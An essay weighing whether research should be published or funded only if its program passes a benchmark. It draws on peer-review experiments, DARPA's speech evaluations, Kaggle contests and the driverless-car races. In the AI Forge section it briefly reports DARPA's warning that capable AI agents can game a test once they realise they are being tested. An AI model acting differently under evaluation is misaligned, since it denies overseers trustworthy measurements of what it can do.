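# Should research be published or funded only if its program passes a public benchmark?

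## What a benchmark gate is and why it is proposed

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare computer programs. Journals, conferences and funders mostly choose which work on such programs to accept or fund by peer review, in which a few specialists read the submission and give their opinion. Suppose researchers tell an editor they have written a better program for planning delivery routes, or ask a grant officer for money to build one. Should the specialists' opinion decide, or should someone first run the program on a benchmark and reject the work if it scores badly?

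A benchmark gate is a rule that a journal or funder accepts work only if its program reaches a stated result on a stated benchmark. It rejects work that fails, however much the reviewers like the idea. Reviewers may still reject work that passes if they find the paper trivial or think its explanation of the program's success is wrong. The strictest form of the proposal covers every paper or project about a computer program. Milder forms apply the rule only to certain fields or set the required result low, and a forecasting journal has had a rule of this kind.

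### The parts of a gate

Anyone who sets up a gate must choose a task set, a scoring rule and a threshold, and decide who runs the program and what happens if it fails.

The tasks and scoring are usually modeled on machine learning benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a typical one as a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks programs by score. One of its examples is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. A program has to name the digit in each image, and the metric is the share it names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so a gate at 95% on MNIST would stop almost no one today.

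The score is an average. If a program $f$ receives $n$ test items $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and $\ell$ measures how wrong each of its answers is, the measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

An editor cares about the average error the program would make over all the items of that kind it might ever be given, which is slightly different from its measured error. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions that together justify estimating one from the other. The test items must be independent of the program, which rules out training on them; they must be independent draws from a single population; and there must be enough of them. On a test of 1,000 items, a program whose true accuracy is 90% will typically score about one percentage point above or below that by chance. If the threshold is also 90%, the program has about an even chance of being admitted.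 With 10,000 items, the typical error shrinks to about a third of a percentage point.

Authors can run the program and report the score, which costs the journal nothing but requires it to trust them. If the journal's staff run it, they need the code, a suitable machine and time to install unfamiliar software. A neutral body could run programs for many journals, but someone would have to pay for it.

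If a program fails the benchmark, the submission can be rejected outright, the researchers can repair the program and try again, or a person can review the result. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, offers a small precedent. For its 2026 meeting, it used software to find references to papers that do not exist. The software also flagged some genuine references, such as those whose foreign titles had been translated into English. Area chairs, the senior volunteers who oversee the reviewers, therefore looked at the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again by hand. The conference rejected papers only after these checks, and allowed appeals, according to its retrospective (ICLR, 2026). Checking a bibliography is far simpler than measuring what a program can do, but it still took at least three people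 for each flagged paper.

### Four thresholds

How strict a gate is depends mostly on its threshold. For example, suppose a program called Courier takes a map with a depot and fifty addresses and returns a route for a delivery van. The benchmark consists of 200 such maps, and the score is the average length of the routes.

The mildest gate requires only that the program run. A member of the journal's staff installs Courier, runs it on the 200 maps and gets 200 routes back within the time limit. Courier passes, though nobody has yet checked whether the routes make sense.

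A stricter gate requires correct output. The journal uses a test suite, a set of automatic pass-or-fail checks, to confirm that every route starts and ends at the depot and visits each address once. Courier fails on four maps because it drops one address when two share a building. A gate that requires a program to pass every check rejects Courier, although its authors could fix the fault in an afternoon.

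An even stricter gate requires the program to beat a baseline, a simple or established method that new ones are compared against. For delivery routes, an obvious baseline is to always drive to the nearest address not yet visited. That rule averages 47 kilometres on the benchmark and the repaired Courier averages 41, so Courier passes. The strictest gate requires the program to beat the state of the art, the best result known on the benchmark at the time. The best published program averages 39 kilometres, so Courier fails.

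The result depends on how the benchmark combines these checks. The faulty Courier scored slightly better on length than the repaired one because a van that skips an address drives less, so a gate on kilometres alone would have favoured the faulty version. The scoring rule can also reverse the ranking. If Courier finds its route in one second on a phone, while the 39-kilometre program takes an hour on a server, a benchmark with a one-second limit might well rank Courier first.

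A state-of-the-art threshold also rises with every paper that passes it. Reviewers already apply something like this threshold, so a formal gate at this level would partly formalize an existing habit. Freiesleben and Zezulka use a borrowed phrase, the "iron rule" of machine learning, for the principle that a new method is justified largely by outperforming the best known score. In *Throwback Thursday*, an essay written in 2021 and posted in 2026, Raffel (2026) includes the question "Does this paper get SoTA?" (state of the art) among the bad shortcuts he attributes to overloaded reviewers.

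### Public and held-out tests

Entrants can see the items or scores of a public test while they develop their programs, whereas the organisers of a held-out test keep the items from entrants and use them only for scoring. If the 200 maps are on the web, Courier's authors can adjust the program until it does well on those particular streets, which is overfitting to the test. Keeping the maps private prevents this, but outsiders then cannot rerun the test and must trust whoever holds the maps. Supporters of a gate who want a test that anyone can run therefore tend to favour a public one. A held-out test also becomes partly public if a journal lets authors resubmit as often as they like and tells them their score each time, since they can use the scores to adjust their programs.

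Statistical theory recommends keeping test data hidden, but machine-learning researchers put their test sets online for everyone, according to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on just one of these, a set of tiny pictures called CIFAR-10. The practice worked better than theory predicted in one respect. Popular programs ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, although their accuracy figures did not carry over from one dataset to another. This favours a gate that requires a program to beat a baseline over one that requires a fixed score, such as 90%, at least for the kinds of programs tested in those years.

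### Journals and funders

A journal decides what enters the scientific record after the work is done, when there is a program to run. A funder has to decide before there are results, and often before there is a program. A gate at that stage must therefore test a prototype, the applicants' previous program, or the funded program at intervals, with the next payment depending on the score.

Payment by stages is closest to how benchmarks began. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research funder within the US military, had paid for years of artificial intelligence research that delivered far less than promised. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, its staff had trouble telling whether there had been progress on any of the problems. In the late 1980s the agency adopted the common task method, in which researchers work on one shared task with shared data and a neutral party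 scores their work on data they have not seen. This let the funder measure progress, which is easier than measuring promise. Requiring a prototype before the first payment would favour groups that already had the money to build one.

Wrongly refusing a paper also has different consequences from wrongly refusing a grant. If a journal wrongly refuses a paper, its authors can submit it to another journal or post it online unreviewed. If a funder wrongly refuses a project, the program may never exist, and nobody finds out what it would have scored. But the two decisions are linked. In explaining its submission rules for 2027, ICLR says one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. A benchmark gate at a journal would therefore affect grant decisions a year or two later, through applicants' publication lists.

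### Why the question is pressing

Support for a gate draws on doubts about peer review. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another of the largest in machine learning, has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on which reviewers it is assigned.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, randomly divided the reviewers into two committees, and had both committees judge each chosen paper independently. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (25.9%). Two committees deciding at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate, would have disagreed on about 36%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the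 other accepted.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees split on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% expected by chance. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) notes that the 2014 and 2021 experiments remain the only direct measurements. Huang's 95% interval for the rate of split decisions is 19.2% to 32.6% for 2014 and, with the larger sample, 20.2% to 25.8% for 2021, so the small drop between the two years may be only noise.

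To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency or harshness, and the reviewer's private opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, the shared and private parts contributed almost equally to the variation (1.28 against 1.27). Scores had no significant correlation with later citations among 414 accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If citations are a fair guide, which they treat with some caution, a mild gate would mostly repeat work that reviewers already do well, though perhaps with less effort. A severe gate would have to make distinctions that reviewers make badly, so it would need a better score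 than theirs.

It is less clear whether review has become more arbitrary since then. Huang estimated from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that reviewers' ratings distinguished papers steadily less well from 2023 to 2027. The findings are compatible because Huang used final scores, while Arbuzov and colleagues used ratings given before reviewers discussed the papers. Up to 2025, at least, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but fewer papers stood out, so more were close to the line between acceptance and rejection. In a simulation fitted to the 2027 ratings, new reviewers would accept only 47% of the accepted papers again.

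Submissions to machine learning conferences have grown. NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, up from 21,575 in 2025 and 9,122 in 2021, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). Submissions to ICLR rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR fact sheet, 2026), and 40,458 submissions for the 2027 meeting already had public ratings by early November 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning had more than 17,000 reviewers for over 24,000 papers in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took about 188 working years, assuming three hours per review. That assumption is a guess, but halving it would still leave about 94 years of specialists' work.

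Papers have meanwhile become easy to produce, so a paper's prose is no longer the evidence of effort it once was. Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (June 2026) describes his own trials with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision. Given a few earlier papers and a generic outline of how research proceeds, the agent could return a plausible submission after a few hours on a single machine with graphics processors. Raffel rates such papers as good enough for a workshop, the less selective meeting attached to a conference, and adds that reputable conferences have accepted papers produced by more elaborate systems. This is one researcher's report, and his figure of around 40,000 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 is well above the later count of 30,709. It is unknown how much of the growth in submissions comes from agents.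 ICLR's program chairs say that much of it predates tools capable of real research work, and Arbuzov and colleagues found nothing in the ICLR ratings that could test whether agents explain it. But the chairs also complain of AI-made "paper-shaped objects" whose submitters cannot check the main claims.

Conferences have so far responded mainly by limiting who may submit and how many papers they may submit. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, an author may submit at most 20 papers, and only one of those may lack an author qualified to review for the conference. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the rule for new authors and found that it blocked 3.6% of papers and left the quality of accepted papers about the same.

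A gate looks attractive by comparison. It takes machine time instead of a specialist's afternoon, and it gives the same verdict whoever sits on the committee, as long as the program behaves the same way on each run. But a caution from Cortes and Lawrence about reviewers also applies to gates. Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and choose badly. An error that everyone makes in the same direction also falls on the same type of paper every time. ICLR's chairs note that reviewers judge both whether a paper's claims have convincing evidence behind them and whether the finding is new and important. Running a program can help with judging the evidence, but it helps little with judging importance, unless one holds that a better score is what makes work on programs important.

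Some people want journals and funders to publish or fund work on a program only if the program passes an objective test. Others would leave the rating of programs to open competitions and let journals publish without requiring a particular score. A third group wants reviewers to judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, however the program ranks.

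## The case for admitting only programs that pass

A defender of the strictest gate could argue for it in five steps.

1. Referees judge programs unreliably.
2. A shared test is cheap to run, and the same program gets the same score whoever wrote it.
3. A shared test lets unknown researchers prove that their programs work.
4. A shared test stops researchers from making claims that nobody can check.
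5. Journals and funders get these benefits only if they turn away programs that fail.

If all five are true, journals and funders should admit only programs that pass. Much of the argument depends on the last step, which is easy to miss. Someone who accepts only the other four could conclude merely that every paper about a program should report its score on a shared test and let readers judge a low score for themselves.

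The best evidence that referees are unreliable is the pair of NeurIPS experiments, in which committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. An older complaint is that referees are biased, not just inconsistent. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that reviewers in computational linguistics once gave high grades to papers from their own school of thought and low grades to those from rival schools. Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, had adopted scored tests much earlier, and its reviewers gave high grades to papers with good results, whichever school they came from. This is the recollection of Kenneth Church, who was a graduate student in the late 1970s, and not a count of reviews, but it suggests that scores can be fairer to outsiders than referees are.

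### How speech research lost its funding

Most of the evidence for the other steps comes from American research on machine translation and on speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text. Both fields lost the trust of their funders in the 1960s. The linguist Mark Liberman tells the story in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research. John R. Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the team that developed the transistor, had a lot to do with this loss of trust. In 1966 he chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop paying for machine translation.

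Three years later Pierce criticized speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused the field of living on glamour and deceit. He also objected to its methods. The typical researcher, he wrote, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment," since nobody learned anything definite from it.

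After the letter, DARPA still paid for one more attempt, a speech understanding project that began in 1972. According to Liberman's lecture *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015), the project came to be seen as a failure, and DARPA stopped funding it after three years. He says there was no US research funding for speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. He must mean public funding, because IBM paid for Jelinek's group throughout.

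Church and Hestness describe a similar loss of credibility in the wider field. Each grant proposal promised more than the last, and when the money ran out, researchers declared the old problems solved and moved on to more ambitious ones. When Church was planning to write a paper on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, people told him that the field had already solved it, along with every other problem in syntax. He nervously presented the work anyway in 1988, and the audience was pleased to see a program that worked and could survive a credible evaluation. This history best supports the fourth of the five steps. The field had lost its funding and some of its self-respect because of years of claims that nobody checked.

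### The return of the money

In 1985 DARPA was considering whether to fund speech research again. Charles Wayne, on loan to the agency from the National Security Agency, designed a program to answer Pierce. A neutral body, the government's measurement laboratory (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), would score every group's system on shared data, using an objective measure fixed in advance, so glamour would not help. The groups would then have to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another, so that everyone learned something from each attempt. The program started in 1986 and introduced the common task method at DARPA.

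In *Emerging trends* (2017), a tribute to Wayne, Church argues that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. If he is right, there would have been no public money without scored evaluation.

The people who ran the tests were modest about them. In a 1985 passage quoted in Liberman's lecture, David Pallett of the measurement laboratory wrote that nobody could yet specify a definitive test of a speech recognizer. He added that well-documented tests on widely available recordings could still provide useful data, with "limited, predictive power," but that tests on private recordings offered little objective information. Many researchers disliked the new testing system and complained that they felt as if they were back in first grade.

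### How an evaluation worked

Each round began with an argument about the rules. George Doddington of SRI International, a research institute in California, chaired the committee that settled them in the early 1990s. Most of its twelve members came from companies and universities that built speech recognizers, and Pallett sat on it for NIST. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* describes how the committee tried and failed to agree on one standard set of conditions for a trial run in February 1992. Some members wanted no limits on training data, so that groups could improve their programs by collecting more. Others wanted everyone to train on the same recordings, since otherwise nobody could tell a better method from a bigger collection. The committee recommended several alternatives instead. A shared test may be impartial once it exists, but here the future entrants had to negotiate what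 it would measure.

The November 1993 round gave both sides what they wanted. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation* (Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues) describes a central test that all eleven participating groups had to take. Their programs had to transcribe people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. In one version, groups could train their programs on anything. In the other, they had to use a fixed amount of recorded speech and the same language model, the part of a recognizer that estimates which words are likely to follow which.

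After the committee published the rules, the groups received recordings with correct transcripts for training. The fixed version allowed about 37,200 utterances, or 62 hours of speech. The groups also had NIST's scoring software and a smaller development set for adjusting their programs, so they could measure their progress as often as they liked. The organisers held back a further set of recordings for the evaluation. This set was small, typically with ten speakers each reading 20 to 40 sentences. Every group ran its program on these recordings within a set period, and NIST scored the results.

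The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate. If a program replaces $S$ of the speaker's words with wrong ones, leaves out $D$ words and inserts $I$ words that the speaker never said, and the correct transcript has $N$ words, then

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

The program's first tests, known as Resource Management, used questions about naval ships. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) reprints one example: "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" A speech recognizer that returned "How many chips were Galveston May 3rd" would have one wrong word and one missing word out of eight, an error rate of 25%.

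Finally, the groups met to present their methods and scores, and the cycle started again. Researchers spoke of being tested twice a year. The definition of the main test stayed the same for several years at a time, so a falling error rate meant the programs were getting better, not that the questions were getting easier.

The 1993 round also offered nine optional tests on harder problems such as background noise, unfamiliar microphones and speakers with foreign accents. No group entered the test that used articles from a different newspaper, the *San Jose Mercury*. Groups could have had many reasons to skip it in a busy first year, but their absence fits the suspicion that people work on what the sponsor requires.

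The scores affected who stayed funded less directly than a gate would. DARPA made groups take the test and explain their methods, but Liberman's history of the program mentions no score below which a group lost its money. A manager who saw one group fall behind year after year presumably took that into account at renewal. In Liberman's account, though, the scores mattered most for the program as a whole. They gave DARPA proof of gradual progress to justify steady funding for decades, even before anyone had a product that the public wanted. DARPA's language programs also set numerical goals. AI Magazine (2020), introducing a history by Liberman and Wayne, credits them with "crisp, aggressive, and quantitative technical objectives" and strong multiyear funding. Such goals are closer to a gate, but they apply to a whole program rather than to each paper.

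Error rates did fall. Summarizing thirty years of such evaluations, Liberman says that the error on a task declines by a fixed percentage each year until it levels off, at a point that depends on the task and the quality of the data. Suppose a program gets 40% of words wrong and the error shrinks by a tenth each year. It is 36% after one year and about 14% after ten. Most of the progress came from many small improvements like this, and Liberman says that a gain of 1% was a reason to celebrate. Progress was not always steady. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, error rates stuck at 20 to 30% around 2000. By 2019, according to Church and Hestness, several companies were reporting rates within the range at which human transcribers disagree with one another, though Church and Hestness doubt that this makes the programs as good as people.

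### Why it worked

Liberman has explained the success several times, with shifting emphasis. In the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), he wrote that the original purpose was to prevent fraud, but that the most important effects may have been to make it easier for newcomers to join and to speed up communication among researchers. A group that wanted to work on speech no longer had to invent a problem and collect its own recordings. The evaluations also created a community that shared methods and results, and Liberman reports in his 2015 lecture that many groups valued this enough to take part without DARPA money.

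This is the main historical support for the claim that a shared test helps unknown researchers, but Liberman gives no count of newcomers. Some groups also could not yet handle the computing in the full central test, so the 1993 organisers had to add a smaller version with a 5,000-word vocabulary and about 12 hours of training speech.

The lecture also explains that because the scoring was automatic and the software public, a researcher could alter a program, score it on the development data and keep the change if the error fell. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing their own programs every hour. That supports the second step, at least once somebody has paid for the test. The cost was a serious concern. The committee that designed the speech collection, chaired by Janet Baker, chose to build most of it from people reading aloud. Spontaneous speech would have been more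 realistic, but Doddington explains that it was slow and expensive to transcribe.

In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho argues that the common task method, which he calls the common task framework, is the crucial and unappreciated reason for the success of predictive modeling. He writes that its combination with a research culture that values prediction is the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

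Liberman's account supports the claims about impartiality and checking but fits the strict proposal less well. The test data are secret, so outsiders cannot run the test themselves, and the neutral referee only reports a score, without rejecting anybody. Most of his explanations don't depend on rejection either. A group with a mediocre score could still learn from the others and come back with a better program.

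The closest precedent for the strict position is the "iron rule" that a new method should beat the state of the art. Researchers expect this of one another, so no funder has to enforce it. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the phrase from Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In an essay for the institute, Hardt calls competition on leaderboards the main way machine learning has advanced. He points to ImageNet, which guided improvements in image recognition through nearly a decade of fierce competition. He argues that anyone who thinks progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

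Hardt grants the usual criticisms of benchmarks and describes their success as something people noticed in hindsight rather than a scientific lesson. That makes it risky to turn the practice into a rule. If nobody is sure why it worked, an editor who copies only the demand for a winning score may leave out what mattered.

### Governments as test setters

Some recent proposals would have governments use benchmarks to steer AI research. *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (Krier and Wang, 2025) proposes a US office that would commission tests on nationally important problems that companies neglect, such as predicting from early data which drugs will succeed in the last stage of clinical trials. The office would pay outside experts to build each test, then endorse it and host a public leaderboard. A twelve-month pilot would produce five tests for $50 million, half for the tests and half for staff,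 workshops and expert advice.

Krier and Wang argue that whenever a benchmark becomes widely used, the ability it measures improves. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems released in 2024. No model scored above 2% at release, and within months the best score was 25%. But models were getting better at mathematics generally in those months, so the rise doesn't show how much the benchmark contributed.

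Their budget allows $5 million for each test, and they report that building one earlier benchmark, TheAgentCompany, took 3,000 hours of work. Running a finished test may cost almost nothing, but a journal that publishes on fifty kinds of program would need fifty tests and would have to replace them as programs improved. The office would not refuse anyone, and laboratories would work on its benchmarks for the prestige.

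DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), by contrast, is a guide for university teams that want funding for research on making AI systems understandable, controllable and resistant to attack. DARPA runs the program jointly with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The guide lists fifteen challenges, each written as a question with no numerical target. Teams apply with proposals and pitches.

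In the guide, benchmarks are mainly something the research should produce. DARPA says that results from today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in the real world, and that capable agents can game a test once they learn they are taking one. It asks for evaluations that change over time and disrupt the agent's surroundings to see how it fails. DARPA built its speech program around scored tests, but it is now funding research in areas where it says good enough tests do not yet exist. Requiring programs in those areas to pass a benchmark would mean using inadequate tests or waiting for better ones.

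### From shared tests to a gate

The speech program is good evidence for shared tests but weaker evidence for rejecting everything that fails one, partly because DARPA controlled funding, not publication. A group without a DARPA contract could still publish or find another sponsor. If every journal in a field required programs to pass the same test, a researcher whose program failed could publish only on an unreviewed website.

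Jelinek's group at IBM developed its statistical approach to speech recognition in the 1970s and early 1980s, when most American researchers were working on very limited problems or had left the field. The approach later became dominant, and it had developed without having to pass an outside test. The group did compare its algorithms on fixed data with automatic scores, so the case supports testing. But the group chose to do this, and IBM could keep paying for an idea through years when a public test might have ranked it behind its rivals.

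Another weakness is that the history comes from a field where things went well, and is told largely by participants. Liberman, who worked in DARPA's language programs from the mid-1980s, lists many other problems to which researchers have applied the method, from parsing to image analysis, and says that steady progress almost always follows. Checking that would require a list of every common task ever started, including those that researchers quietly abandoned. Some disappointments are on record. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, entrants tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly, and researchers began to ask whether such outcomes are predictable at all. Church and Hestness say that a lack of good scoring held back part-of-speech tagging for decades, because an automatic score could not distinguish a program's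 mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion about how to tag a word.

Other things changed while error rates fell. Liberman also credits the success of language technology to the huge growth of digital text, and to better statistical methods with the computing power to use them. In his judgment, the change in research culture was probably more important than either, but he does not measure this. DARPA also restored funding and introduced the tests at the same time, so we cannot tell from the program what the same money would have done without the tests. The fixed version of the 1993 test removes part of the problem, since a group could not win it by collecting more speech. But it compares groups within a single round, and all of them took the test.

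There is some evidence that compulsion helped at the start. The idea of a shared test is much older than Wayne's program. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on recognizing handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers. Hardt says benchmarks then saw some use in the 1960s, lay dormant through the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s. Freiesleben and Zezulka think DARPA had the authority and resources to make them a norm. This is the best historical support for the fifth step, but DARPA compelled people only to take the test.

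The habit spread well beyond DARPA's contracts. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on language processing used a published dataset or a formal measure. At the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods. He says that researchers now work this way even when no funder requires it. Reviewers may have helped enforce the practice, since by 2019 Church and Hestness thought reviewers were judging papers more on numbers than on insight. Shared tests became nearly universal in the field without a formal pass mark.

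## The case for leaving the rating to competitions

Supporters of competitions want contest organisers, rather than journals, to test and rate programs. They think that a contest with new tasks, hidden answers and a deadline measures programs better than a standing benchmark could. Journals could then publish papers for other reasons, such as a new idea, an instructive failure or a good explanation of why one program beat another. A paper about a program that came fortieth could still be published, with the rank included.

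Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue for the first half of this position in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They define a competition as a task with an objective scoring rule that independent teams all attempt during the same limited period. They wrote the paper while working at Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts such contests, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They ask little of journals beyond more papers that pool the results of many contests, as medical researchers do with trials.

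### Why the tasks have to be new

Sculley and colleagues think that drawing test items from the same population as the training items worked well for programs such as spam filters but works poorly for language models. People expect these models to handle unfamiliar problems, but the models have trained on so much text that a test item may closely resemble something in it, and a correct answer could then come from memory. The researchers therefore call for tests in which no item is too similar to anything the model has seen, but they don't specify how similar is too similar.

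Sculley and colleagues worry mainly about leakage, which is any flaw in a test that lets a program use information it should not have. One kind is contamination, where test items turn up in the training data. As a strict rule of thumb, they propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model. If they are right, a fixed public benchmark that anyone can rerun cannot stay trustworthy, and the strictest gate needs such a benchmark. They would repeat the procedure with new tasks instead of rerunning the same test. In a competition, all the teams face the new tasks at the same time, so the tasks are equally new to everyone.

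The rule is deliberately cautious, since a model might never be trained on a test that someone has posted. They support it by reporting that every major language model they have tried contains detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets, but they do not measure how much this raises scores. They also say they were surprised that years of heavy use did so little damage to the rankings on older image benchmarks, so their case depends on language models being different.

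Some contests avoid leaks by asking questions that nobody can answer yet. In CAFA 5, a contest to predict what proteins do, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins whose functions biologists had not yet determined in the laboratory. The organisers waited several months, then scored the predictions against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize, for programs that fix software, freezes the entries for three months and then tests them on problems people reported in the meantime. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians instead wrote new problems.

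A journal would find these methods hard to copy. Papers arrive all year, so by the second submission the tasks would already have been used. The journal would have to write new tasks for each paper, reuse the old ones, or make authors wait for a common test date, which would amount to running a contest.

Contests can leak information too, as Sculley and colleagues acknowledge. In one Kaggle contest, programs had to spot artificial signals that the organisers had added to radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time without resetting the timestamps, so the timestamps revealed the answers. The code that added the signals also used less precise arithmetic than the background recordings, which left a tiny difference that programs could detect. In an earthquake contest, a few teams found and exploited a research paper that described the test data.

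According to the paper, thousands of entrants find such flaws quickly and share them, which is an advantage over a journal whose staff test one program at a time. But a team that finds a leak the day before the deadline has a good reason not to share it.

### How a Kaggle contest works

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports that Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010 and that Google bought it in 2017. Suppose a delivery company uses Kaggle to host a contest for shorter routes, and the researchers who wrote Courier, the route planner from the earlier example, enter.

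The company first publishes training data, perhaps 5,000 maps with the best known route for each. It keeps another 1,000 maps hidden. Teams write and upload their programs, and Kaggle runs each one on the hidden maps without a network connection, so no program can send the maps to the team that wrote it. In the older type of contest, teams download the test items without the answers and upload only their predictions. Kaggle has started to hold back the test data in some contests because entrants were studying it, according to *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a chapter in Packt's handbook for competitors.

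Kaggle divides the test items into a public and a private part, usually at random. Here, the public part is 300 maps. After each entry, a team sees its average score on them, and the public leaderboard ranks the teams by this score. Nobody sees a score on the other 700 maps until the contest is over. Each team may enter only a few times a day, which limits how much it can learn about the public maps by trial and error. Before the deadline, each team chooses its final entries, usually two. Kaggle then reveals the private leaderboard, which decides the prizes.

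The invented table below shows how five teams might finish. The scores are average route lengths, so lower is better.

| Team | Entries | Public score (km) | Public rank | Private score (km) | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshift | 160 | 38.1 | 1 | 40.2 | 4 |
| Polder | 45 | 38.6 | 2 | 39.0 | 1 |
| Courier | 12 | 39.3 | 3 | 39.4 | 2 |
| Halfway | 90 | 39.5 | 4 | 40.6 | 5 |
| Tram | 8 | 39.9 | 5 | 39.8 | 3 |

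Nightshift entered 160 times and kept every change that lowered its public score. Some changes were real improvements, but others only happened to suit those 300 maps, so the team falls from first to fourth. Tram did nothing clever, but it hardly used the public leaderboard and rises two places.

If a team tests 100 versions of a program, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 1,000 public items and keeps the best, its score will be about 2.4 percentage points too high on average, assuming the versions' errors are independent. Versions of one program usually make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that in Kaggle contests the public ranking has predicted the private one remarkably well.

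Choosing final entries guards against the same kind of luck. Some other platforms score every entry on the private part, and if they count the best score, a team with 160 entries has 160 chances to be lucky.

Organisers usually inspect the winners' code before they pay, to check that it follows the rules and reproduces the score. They can also change the rules when entrants find ways around them, whereas an author would object if a journal did this halfway through review. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* is a notice to entrants in a 2026 contest unconnected with the ARC Prize described below. For the second phase, the organisers cut each team's daily entries from 50 to 10 and warned that code they had allowed in the first phase could now lead to disqualification.

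### Two races in the desert

DARPA, whose speech programs relied on shared tests, has also run open contests with large prizes. In 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a desert course in under ten hours. According to DARPA's report to Congress (2006), fifteen vehicles started on March 13. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse when it reached some sagebrush, and the best covered about 7 of the 142 miles, so nobody won the prize.

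No vehicle finished the course in DARPA's first race, so a journal that published only work on vehicles that could finish would have had nothing to publish. DARPA announced a second race the next day (DARPA, 2014) and later doubled the prize. For the second race, 195 teams applied, 160 of them new.

Only 25 vehicles could run on the route, so DARPA had to choose among the teams. It first asked each team for a five-minute video of its vehicle, and at least two technical staff members rated each of the 136 videos it received. Staff then visited 118 teams, watched each vehicle make three runs on a 200-metre course with obstacles, and assessed each team's management plan. The 43 semifinalists spent eight days at a California racetrack, running their vehicles on a 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked satellite positioning. DARPA sent 23 of them to the final.

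Teams knew the general area of the final course, but DARPA closed that area to them ten weeks before the race and revealed the exact route only two hours before each team's start, so the course was a held-out test. DARPA timed each vehicle, and the whole prize would go to the team with the fastest vehicle to finish within ten hours.

Stanford University's vehicle, Stanley, won the race on October 8, 2005, in 6 hours and 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of the second-place vehicle. Four vehicles finished the 132 miles within the time limit, and a fifth, a large truck that DARPA had stopped at sunset, completed the course the next day. All but one of the finalists went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

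The improvement took only 19 months, but the two courses differed, and without a comparison group we can't tell how far the vehicles would have got without a prize. The race also relied on human judgment, since DARPA's staff eliminated most of the applicants before the final by watching videos and visiting garages. DARPA reports that vehicles with high marks at each stage later did well in the race, which suggests that the staff judged them well. But the rejected vehicles never ran the course, so nobody knows whether one of them would have finished.

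### Points for repairing software

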